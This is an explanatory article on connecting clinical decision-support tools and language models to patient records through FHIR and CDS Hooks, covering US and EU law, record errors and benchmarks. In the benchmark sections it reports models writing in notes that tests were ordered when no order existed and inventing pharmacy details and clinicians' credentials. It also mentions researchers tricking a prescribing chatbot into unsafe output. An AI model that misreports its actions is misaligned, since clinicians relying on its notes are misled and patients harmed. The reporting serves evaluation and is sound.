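| `context`: user and patient | Identifiers for the doctor and the woman |
| `context`: draft orders | Amoxicillin-clavulanate tablets, twice a day for seven days |
| `prefetch`: allergies | Penicillin; rash in 2009 |
| `prefetch`: current drugs | Warfarin, once a day |
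| `prefetch`: kidney function | Estimated filtration rate 48, three weeks ago |
| `fhirServer` and `fhirAuthorization` | The FHIR server's address and a token valid for five minutes |

The service looks up the ingredients of the drug and finds that amoxicillin is a penicillin, which matches the allergy. It then checks the antibiotic against each current drug and finds that it can strengthen the effect of warfarin. The last check concerns the dose. Doctors adjust the dose of this antibiotic when the filtration rate falls below 30, so a result of 48 calls for no warning. The service returns one card:

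| Field in the card | Content in this case |
|---|---|
| `summary` | Penicillin allergy on record. This order contains a penicillin. |
| `indicator` | critical |
| `detail` | Rash in 2009. Also takes warfarin, and this antibiotic can increase the risk of bleeding. |
| `source` | The drug-safety database behind the warning |
| `suggestions` | Cancel this order |
| `overrideReasons` | "Has since taken penicillin safely"; "Allergy entry is wrong" |
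| `links` | An application that lists alternatives |

The card's summary must stay under 140 characters, and its indicator has only three levels: info, warning and critical. HL7 leaves the display to the record software, so the same card could block the screen at one hospital and appear as a coloured line at another. Testing a warning at one hospital therefore doesn't show a supplier how it will appear at others. The woman is still on the call, so the doctor can ask her what happened when she took penicillin, which the service cannot do.

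### Writing the outcome back

A suggestion in CDS Hooks can contain instructions to create, update or delete an entry, which the record software carries out. For example, if the doctor clicks "Cancel this order", the record software deletes the draft order. A SMART application with permission to create entries can write them to the record directly.

CDS Hooks also has a field for actions that need no click. The service proposes them, and the record software can apply them automatically or not. One of HL7's examples updates an order for an MRI scan. Adding a score to such an order may be harmless, but the same field could hold a new prescription. Depending on the hospital's settings, the record software could enter that prescription without a clinician confirming it.

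The record software can report to the service whether a doctor accepted or overrode a card, and why, but it sends no report if the doctor ignores the card. If doctors accept 40 cards, override 10 and ignore 150, the supplier's data will show an acceptance rate of 80%, although doctors accepted only 20% of the cards displayed. A hospital that wants the true rate has to count the cards displayed.

The standards help hospitals less with the rest of the case: the interview summary, what the visiting colleague heard in the woman's chest, and the date of the follow-up call. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs US certification of record software, says in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that it aims to move beyond read-only connections in future requirements. Certification therefore does not guarantee that the software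 will accept such entries from an outside tool, and a hospital should test this before signing a contract. If it does not work, someone will have to copy the summary by hand.

### Four designs

Developers can build decision support into the record software, have the record software call or open it, offer it as a separate website, or let patients fetch their own records for it.

| Design | How the tool gets its data | Main advantage | Main drawback |
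|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the record | Directly from the hospital's database | No extra program, and warnings can appear unprompted | Works with one supplier's software |
| Called or opened by the record | Through standards such as CDS Hooks and SMART | One service can support many hospitals | Each hospital has to set up and maintain the link |
| Separate website | The user types them in | Works wherever there is a browser | Takes time, and the user has to copy the result back |
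| Records fetched at the patient's request | The patient logs in to each provider and gives permission | Can combine records from several providers | The patient may leave a provider out, and the doctor may never see the result |

Velickovski, Ceccaroni and colleagues (2014) compare a similar set of designs in *Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS) for preventive management of COPD patients*. They note that a standalone tool is easy to share because it can be copied to another centre, whereas an integrated tool is hard to move because it depends on a particular record system. They chose a separate service that exchanges data in a standard format.

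Having to find and type in patient data is an obstacle to using decision support. Aljarboa and Miah (2022), in *Discovering adoption barriers of Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 30 general practitioners in Saudi Arabia. All of them saw value in decision support, but some worried about entering a diagnosis, history and test results for every patient while other patients waited. One said the practice already used a record program and drug programs, and another program would mean more work. Sperl-Hillen, Rossom and colleagues (2019), in *Priorities Wizard*, cite a finding that primary care clinicians needed four minutes and 52 mouse clicks to find 80% of the data for judging a patient's heart risk and choosing treatment.

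When a hospital's own doctors hold the video visits, the tool usually fits best as a service that the record software calls, because the doctor already has the chart open and the order goes through the same system. A telemedicine company that sees patients from many hospitals can't count on a connection to all of them. It may have to use records that patients fetch themselves, interview the patients as well, and ask them about allergies and current drugs even when a record has arrived.

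### Three services in use

Priorities Wizard, which HealthPartners in Minnesota introduced in 2006, is an example of a tool closely linked to the record software. When a staff member preparing the patient for the doctor clicks twice, the record software sends encrypted data to a web service, which applies national guidelines and ranks the possible treatments by how much the patient stands to gain from each. The service takes a median of 300 milliseconds, and the result appears in less than a second. Staff print one version for the doctor and a simpler one for the patient. In one published example, a fictitious smoker has an 18.5% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and quitting would lower it by 10 percentage points, so smoking comes first on the list.

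Clinicians used the service at 71% to 77% of the visits it targeted, and paying them to use it made little difference. Sperl-Hillen and colleagues attribute the high use to support from clinic managers and regular feedback on use. In a randomised trial among adults at high risk but without diabetes or heart disease, the service cut ten-year cardiovascular risk by 2.3 percentage points. Because the trial was randomised, the service probably caused the drop. The risk was calculated with a formula that combines blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and other factors, and the estimate of 2,300 fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths per 100,000 patients is projected from that 2.3-point drop. The developers wrote the account themselves, and they call the effect on care relatively modest.

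By 2019 the service was running at 175 clinics in ten states. Adding a health system took four to eight months and $60,000 to $80,000 of programmers' and clinicians' time. Sperl-Hillen and colleagues attributed this partly to shortcomings in the versions of FHIR then available. The standards have since developed, so the cost may now be lower. Heart risk alone triggered the service at 20% to 25% of adult visits. Adding cancer screening raised that to about 60%, but clinicians tended to look at the advice less often as the share grew. A video service would need a different routine, because nobody shows the patient to a room or hands them a sheet of paper. Opening the chart could trigger the calculation, and the patient could see their version of the advice on screen.

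The Mayo Clinic achieved a large change with a tool much more loosely linked to its records. Chaudhry, Tulledge-Scheitel and colleagues (2012), in *Use of a Web-based clinical decision support system*, studied screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that is often fatal if it bursts. US guidelines recommended one ultrasound scan for men aged 65 to 75 who had ever smoked. From January 2008, reception staff typed each patient's clinic number into a web tool, which gathered data from several clinical systems and listed the checks that were due. Staff put a printed copy of the list with the patient's papers. The doctor ordered the scan in the usual ordering system, so the tool read from the record but wrote nothing to it.

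Chaudhry and colleagues compared the first three months of 2007 with the same months of 2008. Among men who had not yet had a scan, the share who received one within 30 days of a visit rose from 3.2% (20 of 622) to 18.2% (112 of 614). Three of the men scanned in 2008 had an aneurysm wider than 5 centimetres, and two of them had surgery. The comparison has no control group, so other changes at the clinic between the two years could account for part of the rise, though chance is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase. Much of the benefit came from finding old scans. About 31% of the men in 2008 had already had their aorta imaged, often for another reason, and a doctor could not have searched for those scans in 15 minutes.

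More than four in five eligible men still went without a scan. Chaudhry and colleagues did not ask why, but suspect that the doctors had no time to deal with every item on the list. Better data exchange would not have solved that problem. They suggest letting patients see the list before the visit, and an online interview could show them the list.

The third service supports the diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways that is common in smokers. Velickovski and colleagues connected it to two existing systems. Linkcare, a platform that clinicians share and patients can reach from home, received all of the service's functions. Arezzo Pathways, which guides clinicians through treatment plans, received only the part that checks the quality of breathing tests. In the UK, more than a quarter of people with a COPD label turned out to have the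 wrong diagnosis, usually because their breathing tests were poorly performed.

A primary care clinician measured the patient's breathing before and after giving a drug that opens the airways. Linkcare, the record platform, sent the full signal from each test to an outside service, which graded it and explained any rejection. Linkcare then sent the measurements and received a probable diagnosis with an explanation and a next step. The messages used an older HL7 format, not FHIR, and replies took seconds. As in CDS Hooks, the outside service calculated the advice and the record platform displayed it.

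The service agreed with a lung specialist in 92% of 323 past cases from the Basque Country. It flagged 78 of the 81 patients whom the specialist judged likely to have COPD, a sensitivity of 96%, and cleared 219 of the other 242, a specificity of 90%. Of the 101 patients it flagged, 23 were false alarms. The result mainly confirms that the rules read a finished breathing test as one expert did. It provides little evidence about the difficult part of diagnosis, because the specialist's category also rested on whether the test showed an obstruction. Velickovski and colleagues did not measure whether patients fared better. They cite a review of trials of decision support for chronic illness, in which 52% of the systems tested for their effect on care improved it, but only 31% of those tested for their effect on patients' health did.

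### Who may obtain the record in the United States

Even when the link works, people need a legal right to use it. In the United States, the main privacy law for medical records, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), lets a hospital share a patient's record with another clinician for treatment without having the patient sign a form, so a remote doctor can obtain the record even if he works elsewhere. A company that processes the data for the hospital must sign a contract limiting how it uses them. Under the contracts for Priorities Wizard, for instance, its operators may use patient data only for the care specified in the agreement.

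HIPAA permits this sharing, but for a long time hospitals and software companies could decline to do it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 therefore prohibits information blocking, which means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The ban applies to healthcare providers, developers of certified record software and exchange networks, with exceptions that include privacy, security and infeasible requests. A developer of certified record software can't refuse a rival's decision-support tool merely to protect its own product, though it can refuse an insecure one.

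Enforcement against information blocking has been weak. Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* reports that developers can now lose their certification if the government finds them blocking information. Olsen's *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (2026) reports that ONC believes fewer companies may be obstructing data flow, but some could be doing so frequently.

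In October 2026 ONC published a rule that cuts 14 of the 60 requirements for certified record software and revises seven more (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Most of it takes effect in late December. The rule removes many older requirements so that ONC can build future ones around FHIR. It also drops the "model cards" that describe AI decision support (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The final version is much less sweeping than the December 2025 proposal and postpones the proposed changes to information blocking (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). The EHR Association (2026), which represents record suppliers and had objected to those changes, welcomed the delay. The existing ban on information blocking and its exceptions still apply for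 now.

The tool needs more than one connection when a patient's records are spread over several hospitals. TEFCA, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement, links networks across the country under a common contract, so that a clinician in one can request records held in another. Because the United States has no national patient number, the networks match people by details such as name, date of birth and address. *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* (Olsen, 2026) reports that ONC, the federal health IT office, has awarded a new contract for policing the framework's rules as the number of records exchanged rises steeply.

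Requests for records need policing because the hospital that receives one often has to rely on its stated purpose. Healthcare Dive's list of stories reports that Epic, which supplies record systems, sued a health information network over alleged misuse of records, and that GuardDog Telehealth admitted in an Epic court case that it had shared records improperly. Honest telemedicine companies have an interest in strict checks, since hospitals that distrust such requests may become slower to answer them.

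### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space, in force since March 2025, gives patients a right to free electronic access to their main health data and gives the clinicians who treat them access to it across borders. Patients can restrict which parts of the record clinicians see. Suppliers of record software will have to build in a standard component for exchanging data and another for logging who has viewed it.

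Few of these duties apply yet. The regulation requires countries to be able to exchange patient summaries and electronic prescriptions from March 2029, and laboratory results, images and hospital discharge reports from March 2031. In the antibiotic example, allergies and current drugs would be covered from 2029 and the kidney result from 2031. Until then, a European telemedicine service depends on national systems, which vary widely.

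### Language models and records that patients pass on

Language-model products use the same connections. The simplest method is to fetch a fixed set of resources through FHIR and add them as text to the model's instructions before the conversation begins. A hospital can also offer the model inside its own software, as Atlantic Health does with PatientGPT. ONC's October rule mentions a newer option, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for supplying language models with information from other programs. With MCP, the model can request the latest kidney result during an interview. A connecting program turns the request into a FHIR query, adds the access token and returns the answer as text. The FHIR server still enforces the permissions.

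A model that chooses what to look up in the record has more freedom than a service that uses CDS Hooks, whose developer has to list the data it needs in advance. The model can follow up an unexpected finding or read a letter that no rule could interpret, but it can also fail to open the allergy list. A sensible design loads allergies, current drugs and kidney function every time and lets the model request only additional data. An antibiotic order can still go through a fixed check when the doctor signs it, whatever the model has suggested.

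Consumer chatbots usually get hospital records through the patient. ChatGPT Health, for example, lets users in the United States connect their medical records. Patients have a legal right to a copy of their records, and a provider generally may not refuse to send it to an app just because the provider thinks the app is a bad choice. The app can then combine information from hospitals that do not share data, which would help the woman if one hospital had recorded her allergy and another had recorded her warfarin.

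Once the copy reaches such an app, HIPAA generally no longer protects it. The law applies to healthcare providers, insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and the companies that work for them. An app that a patient chooses is normally none of these. HIPAA applies if PatientGPT handles her record on behalf of the hospital, but if she sends the same record to a chatbot she subscribes to, the chatbot company's privacy policy largely determines what happens to it. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and it requires many health apps to tell users about a breach. Some states have stricter laws. SMART permissions control which data an app can fetch, but not what the company does with its copy afterwards.

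In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to a chatbot company as well as to a hospital. It treats health data as a special category that a company may process only on listed grounds, such as the patient's explicit consent. The patient can withdraw that consent and ask the company to delete her data. An American patient can stop an app from fetching new records by revoking its access, but whether the company must delete the records it already has depends on its terms and on the state she lives in.

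## Errors in the record, and what is lost without it

A working link delivers whatever the hospital has on file, including any errors. For the woman with the cough, the choice of antibiotic depends on the entries for penicillin allergy, warfarin and kidney result. Any of these could be out of date or belong to someone else, and the tool would still receive a correctly formatted FHIR resource.

### The wrong patient

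Matching people by name, date of birth and address can fail in two ways. If the software doesn't connect the two files of a woman who changed her surname, each file is missing part of her history. If it merges the files of two women who share a name and date of birth, one woman's allergies are recorded as the other's, and this error is harder to spot because the merged chart looks complete.

Language models have done badly at noticing such mix-ups. In *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, researchers gave six models batches of ten emergency visits by one patient. The models had to copy the diagnosis codes from each visit's header into the record, or enter "UNKNOWN" if unsure. In some batches, the researchers replaced one header with another patient's, changed a digit of the record number or altered the age. GPT-4.1 flagged the replaced header in 17.4% of runs and never caught the subtler changes.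 GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it left out answers in 12.6% of cases.

Newer models may do better, but a hospital doesn't have to rely on them for this. An ordinary program can compare the record number, name and date of birth on every item with those of the open chart, and stop at any difference. It can't detect an earlier merge, because by then every item has the same number. The doctor can catch that by asking the patient her name and date of birth, and then which drugs she takes.

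### Records that never arrive

The woman's reaction to penicillin may be on file only at a hospital that does not share data with this one. A search for her allergies then runs correctly but returns nothing. Record software alone does not prevent this. In a policy memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) notes that about 96% of US acute care hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors used certified record systems by 2021. Pharmacists still often find medication discrepancies when patients move between hospitals, practices and pharmacies.

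Many empty results are correct, however. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) has 2,931 questions about individual patients from real hospital data, and for about 24% of them the right answer was that the record held nothing. A tool therefore has to recognise a failed search, and when a successful search finds no allergy, it has to allow for the possibility that the patient has one nobody recorded. Tools built on language models tend to be overconfident. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026), all 16 such systems tested on 750 real patient cases committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed.

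A list of the sources the tool reached, with the date of each search, is more useful to a doctor than "no allergies found" alone. If the list shows only one hospital, the doctor knows to ask where else the patient has been treated.

### Old results and drug lists

The woman's filtration rate of 48 was measured three weeks ago, before the fever. A person with pneumonia who drinks too little can lose kidney function within days, so a dose that suited that rate may now be too high. The remedy is to set a maximum age for each test and treat older results as missing. For chlorthalidone, a drug that makes the body shed water and salt, the Utah memorandum proposes a blood panel on file within 30 days of the first refill. A 30-day limit would accept this woman's result, so the limit should be shorter during an acute illness.

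Drug lists go wrong because "current medication" can mean what was ordered, dispensed or taken. The hospital record lists what doctors ordered, and a dispensing history lists what pharmacies handed over, but the patient may take something different from both. She may have stopped a drug because it made her dizzy, or she may take aspirin from the supermarket, which raises the risk of bleeding when taken with warfarin. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* cites research in which up to half of people with heart disease or diabetes did not keep to their medication plan. Comparing databases does not reveal this, so someone has to go through the list with the patient and ask whether she takes each drug, how much she takes and when she last took it.

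### Codes and units

Besides using different codes, hospitals that use FHIR can add local fields and store the same fact in different resource types, as Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*. Lee and colleagues found the same drug recorded as "Lorazepam" and "LORazepam" in one hospital's data. If a tool searches for the wrong code, the server may return an empty list and no error message, so a faulty mapping can make it look as if the patient does not have the condition.

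Conversion can also lose information. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) had to omit questions about diagnoses from one hospital's converted records because the entries lacked the field that separates a confirmed diagnosis from a suspected one. None of these studies measured how often hospitals map codes wrongly. A hospital can measure this in its own system by creating test patients with known allergies, drugs and results, and running every search the tool uses on them before launch and after each software update.

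Units are a special case of the same problem. Laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) in the United States and in micromoles per litre (µmol/L) in much of Europe. One mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L, so 1.2 mg/dL is about 106 µmol/L. To estimate the filtration rate, many laboratories use the CKD-EPI equation of 2021. For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7 mg/dL, it reads:

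filtration rate = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.7)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age × 1.012

Below 0.7 mg/dL, the exponent is −0.241 instead of −1.2. For a 67-year-old woman, the equation gives these results:

| Value in the record | How the tool reads it | Calculated filtration rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 mg/dL | Correctly | about 50 |
| 106 µmol/L | Correctly, after conversion | about 50 |
| 106 µmol/L | As 106 mg/dL | about 0.2 |
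| 1.2 mg/dL | As 1.2 µmol/L | about 245 |

A filtration rate of 0.2 means that the kidneys have stopped working. The tool would warn against a normal dose, and a doctor talking to a woman who is merely short of breath would probably notice the error. The opposite error is more dangerous because it suppresses a warning that the doctor needs. A woman of the same age with a creatinine of 3.0 mg/dL has a real filtration rate of about 17. The antibiotic from the video visit needs a lower dose when the rate is below 30, but a tool that reads her creatinine as µmol/L calculates a rate of almost 200 and gives no warning.

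Several checks catch unit errors in creatinine results. A FHIR Observation can carry a coded unit beside the number, so the tool should convert from that unit and not calculate if it is missing. The tool can also check the test code, since LOINC, the usual code system for laboratory tests, has separate codes for creatinine by mass and by moles. If someone entered the wrong unit at the source, both the coded unit and the test code may be wrong, so the tool also needs a plausibility range. Adult values lie roughly between 0.2 and 20 mg/dL, or 18 and 1,770 µmol/L, so a reading of 106 mg/dL or 1.2 µmol/L is far outside the range. Comparing the result with the patient's last one also helps, because a jump by a factor of about 88 almost always means the unit changed.

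Range checks work well for creatinine only because the conversion factor is so large. The factor for blood sugar is only 18, and a reading of 25 is possible in either unit. That reading is dangerously high in mmol/L and dangerously low in mg/dL, so a tool should prompt for a new measurement if the unit is missing.

### Tests of language models on FHIR records

A model that searches the record can make all these mistakes and others. The full record is too large to give to the model, though that would be the simplest design. In Lee and colleagues' data, an average patient's full record contained about 9,000 resources and came to about 3 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads). The model therefore has to search the record, and may miss relevant information.

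| Test | Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | September 2025 | Answer questions about one patient | 50% correct (o4-mini) |
| Knorr and colleagues | May 2026 | The same kind of questions, after special training | 77% correct (Qwen3-8B) |
| Liu and colleagues | May 2026 | Complete 100 long physician tasks | 46% completed (GPT-5.5) |
| Cuturrufo and colleagues | November 2026 | Judge claims and cite the exact records | 41%, or 51% with a hint (GPT-5.6 Luna) |

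The rise from 50% to 77% came from training a small model by trial and error on questions from this benchmark. Knorr and colleagues write that the model learned the structure and conventions of the server it worked with. That is encouraging for a hospital that can train a model on its own system, but the score doesn't show how well the model would do at another hospital.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harder tasks, taken from real cases in which a family doctor had asked a specialist for advice. A model had to find the data, reach a judgement, place orders and write a note, which took 27 calls to the record on average. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 32%. GPT-5.5 completed only 28% in all three attempts. Missing any one of several required elements failed the task. Wrong conclusions were rare,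 and models more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

Models have scored much higher on easier tests. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, report that GPT-4.1 scored 91% on a revised version of MedAgentBench, a set of 300 mostly short tasks. But only three of the original tasks require a medication order, according to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), so the benchmark barely tests prescribing. It also returns a success message to the model without saving the order. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent one such order to the record server, the server rejected it.

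The main experiment repeated each of 50 tasks five times with identical inputs. At a higher randomness setting, the larger of two small models placed orders in 43 tasks, and in all 43 its orders differed between runs. In 28 of these, the differences were in clinical content, such as the test, the recorded value or the dose. A hospital could run either model on its own hardware, and larger models may be more consistent. But a supplier that tests each case only once cannot know whether its product's orders vary in this way.

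#### Reading the status of an entry

Cuturrufo and colleagues tested whether a model could do something narrower, which was to interpret individual FHIR entries correctly. These entries have a status that changes their meaning. A prescription entry shows that someone ordered a drug, not that the patient received it, and a result with the status "entered-in-error" is not a negative result. The team made versions of 225 synthetic patients' charts that differed only in the decisive entry. For example, a vaccination might be recorded as complete, recorded as not done, missing, or recorded as both. The model had to label a claim about the vaccination as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or conflicting, and cite exactly the right entries.

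GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 40.7% of 3,600 tasks under strict scoring. When the researchers added a hint that FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished", the rate rose to 51.3%. Ignoring citations, 61.5% of answers were correct without the hint and 73.0% with it. In a second group of patients, GPT-5.6 Terra's strict score rose from 36% to 80% with the hint, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear gain.

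Yet the hint made Luna less accurate on charts that held no evidence for the claim. It labelled 49.2% of these correctly without the hint and 29.3% with it. Without the hint, Luna often failed to find the visit and reported a lack of evidence, which happened to be right. A hospital that checked only whether answers were correct would have counted these failed searches as successes. With the hint, Luna found the visit every time but often misjudged its contents. Of the 226 labels that went from right to wrong, 170 came from cases where Luna had found the visit only with the hint.

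Full instructions worked much better than a hint. In edited records of 74 real patients, the team told the models how to interpret every relevant status. Strict success rose from 63% to 97% for Luna and 99% for Terra. Both models recognised missing evidence in all 148 cases, whereas before Luna had done so in one case and Terra in none. A hospital's developers can write such rules for their own system, but the rules have to be complete. An accurate but partial note about laboratory results raised Luna's unsupported claims from 3 to 15 of the 32 cases with missing evidence.

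Workload also affects accuracy. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, gave models batches of retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks. When a single agent handled all the tasks, accuracy fell from 73.1% with 5 tasks to 16.6% with 80. With a separate agent for each task, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 65.3%. A service that works through a night's requests should start a new session for each patient.

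### Summaries that omit or invent

Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, argue that patient data the model never finds will be a bigger problem for clinical tools than invented facts, which have been the focus of public discussion. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to see. A doctor can look up an invented allergy, but if the summary leaves out a real one, the doctor has no hint of what to look for.

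The evidence only partly supports them. In tests by Liu and colleagues, failure to retrieve data accounted for 10% of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints, compared with 42.5% for clinical reasoning and 28.1% for documentation. Many of the reasoning failures were also omissions, but the model had left out things it should have concluded or added, so better search alone would not fix them. Models also contradict data they can access. Claude Opus 4.6 described one patient as not taking an acid-reducing drug, although the chart listed pantoprazole, which is one.

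In another common failure, the model wrote the right action in its note but never created the order, so the note was false even though it contained no false fact about the patient. A doctor who reads "blood test ordered" will wait for a result that cannot come. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found the same kind of fault in services that talk to patients, along with made-up pharmacy details and clinicians' credentials. The best models in that test also used the record well. GPT-5.5, for example, declined a beta-blocker for a patient with asthma. A program can catch invented actions by checking each claimed order against the orders in the system, and invented facts by requiring each statement to link to the record entry behind it, which the reviewer can open.

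### How a false statement stays in the record

Suppose the interview summary for the woman with the cough wrongly contains "no drug allergies". She may have misunderstood the question, or the model may have made it up. The remote doctor signs the summary along with everything else, and the error enters her record. Next month another hospital's tool copies it into a new summary. A later doctor sees that the two summaries agree and takes the second as confirmation of the first, although both come from the same mistake. The remote doctor has this problem too, because comparing the tool's proposal with its own summary cannot reveal an error they share.

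Models often accept errors in the record. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in which researchers added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. In one case, the false advice was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet should drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. The form of the text made a difference. heise online's *Medical False Statements* reports that models accepted about 8.9% of false claims taken from Reddit but close to half of those in discharge notes, even though they were instructed to look for errors. Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims.

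People can also deliberately put false statements into a conversation. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported in March 2026 that security researchers had made Doctronic's public chatbot produce unsafe medical output. The company replied that its Utah system works differently, taking the patient's medication list from their records and renewing only existing prescriptions. These limits protect the prescription, but not a doctor elsewhere who later reads a false note and acts on it.

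The best defence against errors in the record is to keep the origin of each statement visible. "Patient reports no allergies, online interview, 3 December" shows the doctor that the statement may need checking, which "no allergies" alone does not. In FHIR, the Provenance resource records where an entry came from. The reviewing doctor also needs the patient's own words and the original entries, and should confirm with the patient any statement that the treatment depends on. If someone later finds an error, marking the entry as wrong corrects only that copy, and the hospital still has to tell everyone who received another copy.

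### Must a renewal service see the full record?

Utah had to decide how much of this matters when software renews a prescription. Doctronic's service relies on a dispensing history from Surescripts, a US network that carries prescription data. Critics objected that the service lacked access to patients' full records, and the American College of Physicians urged the state's medical licensing board to press for strong safeguards. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) is the state's 21 April reply to the board members who had objected to the programme. The memorandum followed two weeks later.

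A full record may hold information that a dispensing history lacks: laboratory results, blood pressure readings, allergies and new diagnoses, such as kidney disease or a pregnancy. It may also hold a hospital letter showing that a doctor stopped a drug or changed its dose while the old prescription still looks active. For example, a man who has used apixaban, a drug against clots, for two years may have a dispensing history that shows regular refills and a hospital record that shows his creatinine doubled last month. A doctor who saw only the dispensing history would have no reason to hesitate to renew the prescription.

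The office then argues that requiring the full record would hold the AI to a standard that several existing ways of obtaining prescription drugs do not meet. Emergency doctors often prescribe without a patient's full history. In family practices, a covering doctor may approve a queue of renewals with little review of each. Telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met, and most states let pharmacists give an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. In Utah, such a refill can cover 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

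It set out three options:

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do |
|---|---|
| A: hard requirement | Renew only after retrieving the record through a network such as TEFCA, or after the patient agrees to a free video or phone visit with one of its clinicians |
| B: soft requirement | Recommend one of these on the first or second visit, and record the reason if the patient declines |
| C: no change | Continue on the dispensing history |

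The office chose B. It reasoned that the list of about 190 permitted drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring, and that a doctor reviews every renewal in the pilot's first phase. It also expected the recorded reasons to show why patients' records are so hard to obtain.

The comparison with ordinary practice is the weakest part of the argument, for reasons given in the memorandum itself. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. The office also admits that data collected over time matter most in chronic care, which is the kind of care Doctronic's service provides. The comparison shows that other channels often work without the record, but not that they do so safely, and the memorandum gives no rate of harm for any of them. A covering doctor hurrying through a queue can also open the chart when something looks odd.

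The argument from the drug list has a similar problem, because the list still includes drugs for which the record matters. In the last section of its memorandum, the office proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. For apixaban and rivaroxaban, it proposes requiring screening questions before each refill, current laboratory values on file and regular visits to a doctor. These rules would make part of the record mandatory, which is what the man with the failing kidneys needs. Review by a doctor in the first phase is a temporary safeguard, and a reviewer who sees only the dispensing history lacks the same facts as the software.

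The office's argument about access is stronger, but overstated. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and warns that option A would shut many of them out. But option A lets patients without a retrievable record have a free remote visit instead. Of these patients, it would exclude only those who refuse the visit. Everyone who asks for a renewal has had a prescriber, so a record usually exists, even if it can't be retrieved through a network.

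Refusing a renewal also carries risks, since a person who runs out of blood pressure tablets may stop taking them. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Some people skip their medicines because of cost or side effects, and faster renewal would not help them. But for a stable patient on a low-risk drug, a missed month may well be worse than a renewal without the latest blood test.

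That favours a rule that depends on the drug. Where kidney function or another test determines the safe dose, a drug would not be renewed without a recent result, and option B would apply to the rest. With its last section included, the memorandum comes close to this. To test the choice, Doctronic could count how often, among patients who share their record, the record would have changed a decision based on the dispensing history alone, but the memorandum does not require this. Patients who share may differ from those who decline, but the state would still learn more about safety from a rough count than from a list of reasons for declining.

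## What can be examined when the patient is at home

The remote doctor can clear up some doubts about the record by asking the woman with the cough, but he cannot learn from her answers what her lungs sound like. What he can observe depends on whether he reaches her by text, telephone or video, which devices she owns, and whether anyone can visit her.

### What each channel shows

| Channel | What the clinician can observe | What is still missing |
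|---|---|---|
| Text | The patient's own account, and any photos they send | Voice, breathing, appearance, and anything the patient does not mention |
| Telephone | Also slurred speech, confusion, coughing, pauses for breath | Everything visible |
| Video | Also skin changes, swelling, breathing rate, movement | Touch, heart and lung sounds, fine detail in poor light |
| Video with home devices | Also temperature, blood pressure, oxygen level | Touch, and certainty that the readings are right |
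| Home visit | Also touch, a stethoscope, measurements by a trained person | Scans and most laboratory tests |

The list of signs visible by video largely follows the review *Nursing teleconsultation in primary health care*. *Translating primary care to telehealth* found that 78% of the time in face-to-face consultations about diabetes and cardiovascular disease went on tasks without any physical examination, but 88% of the consultations included at least one examination. Patients could do most of these examinations at home with equipment that is easy to buy, except listening to the chest. A companion analysis of children's visits, also called *Translating primary care to telehealth*, lists looking into the ears, nose and throat as another task that transfers poorly.

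A decision-support tool can use only the information that the consultation channel provides. If a summary does not mention swollen legs, the legs may still be swollen, just as a patient with no recorded allergy may still have one. The tool therefore needs a separate entry for "not examined".

### Breathlessness, abdominal pain and rash

A breathless patient who types her symptoms may never mention how bad the breathlessness is. On the telephone the doctor can hear her stop for air, and on video he can count her breaths and see whether she is straining her neck muscles to breathe. Hearing wheezing and crackling in the lungs usually requires a stethoscope.

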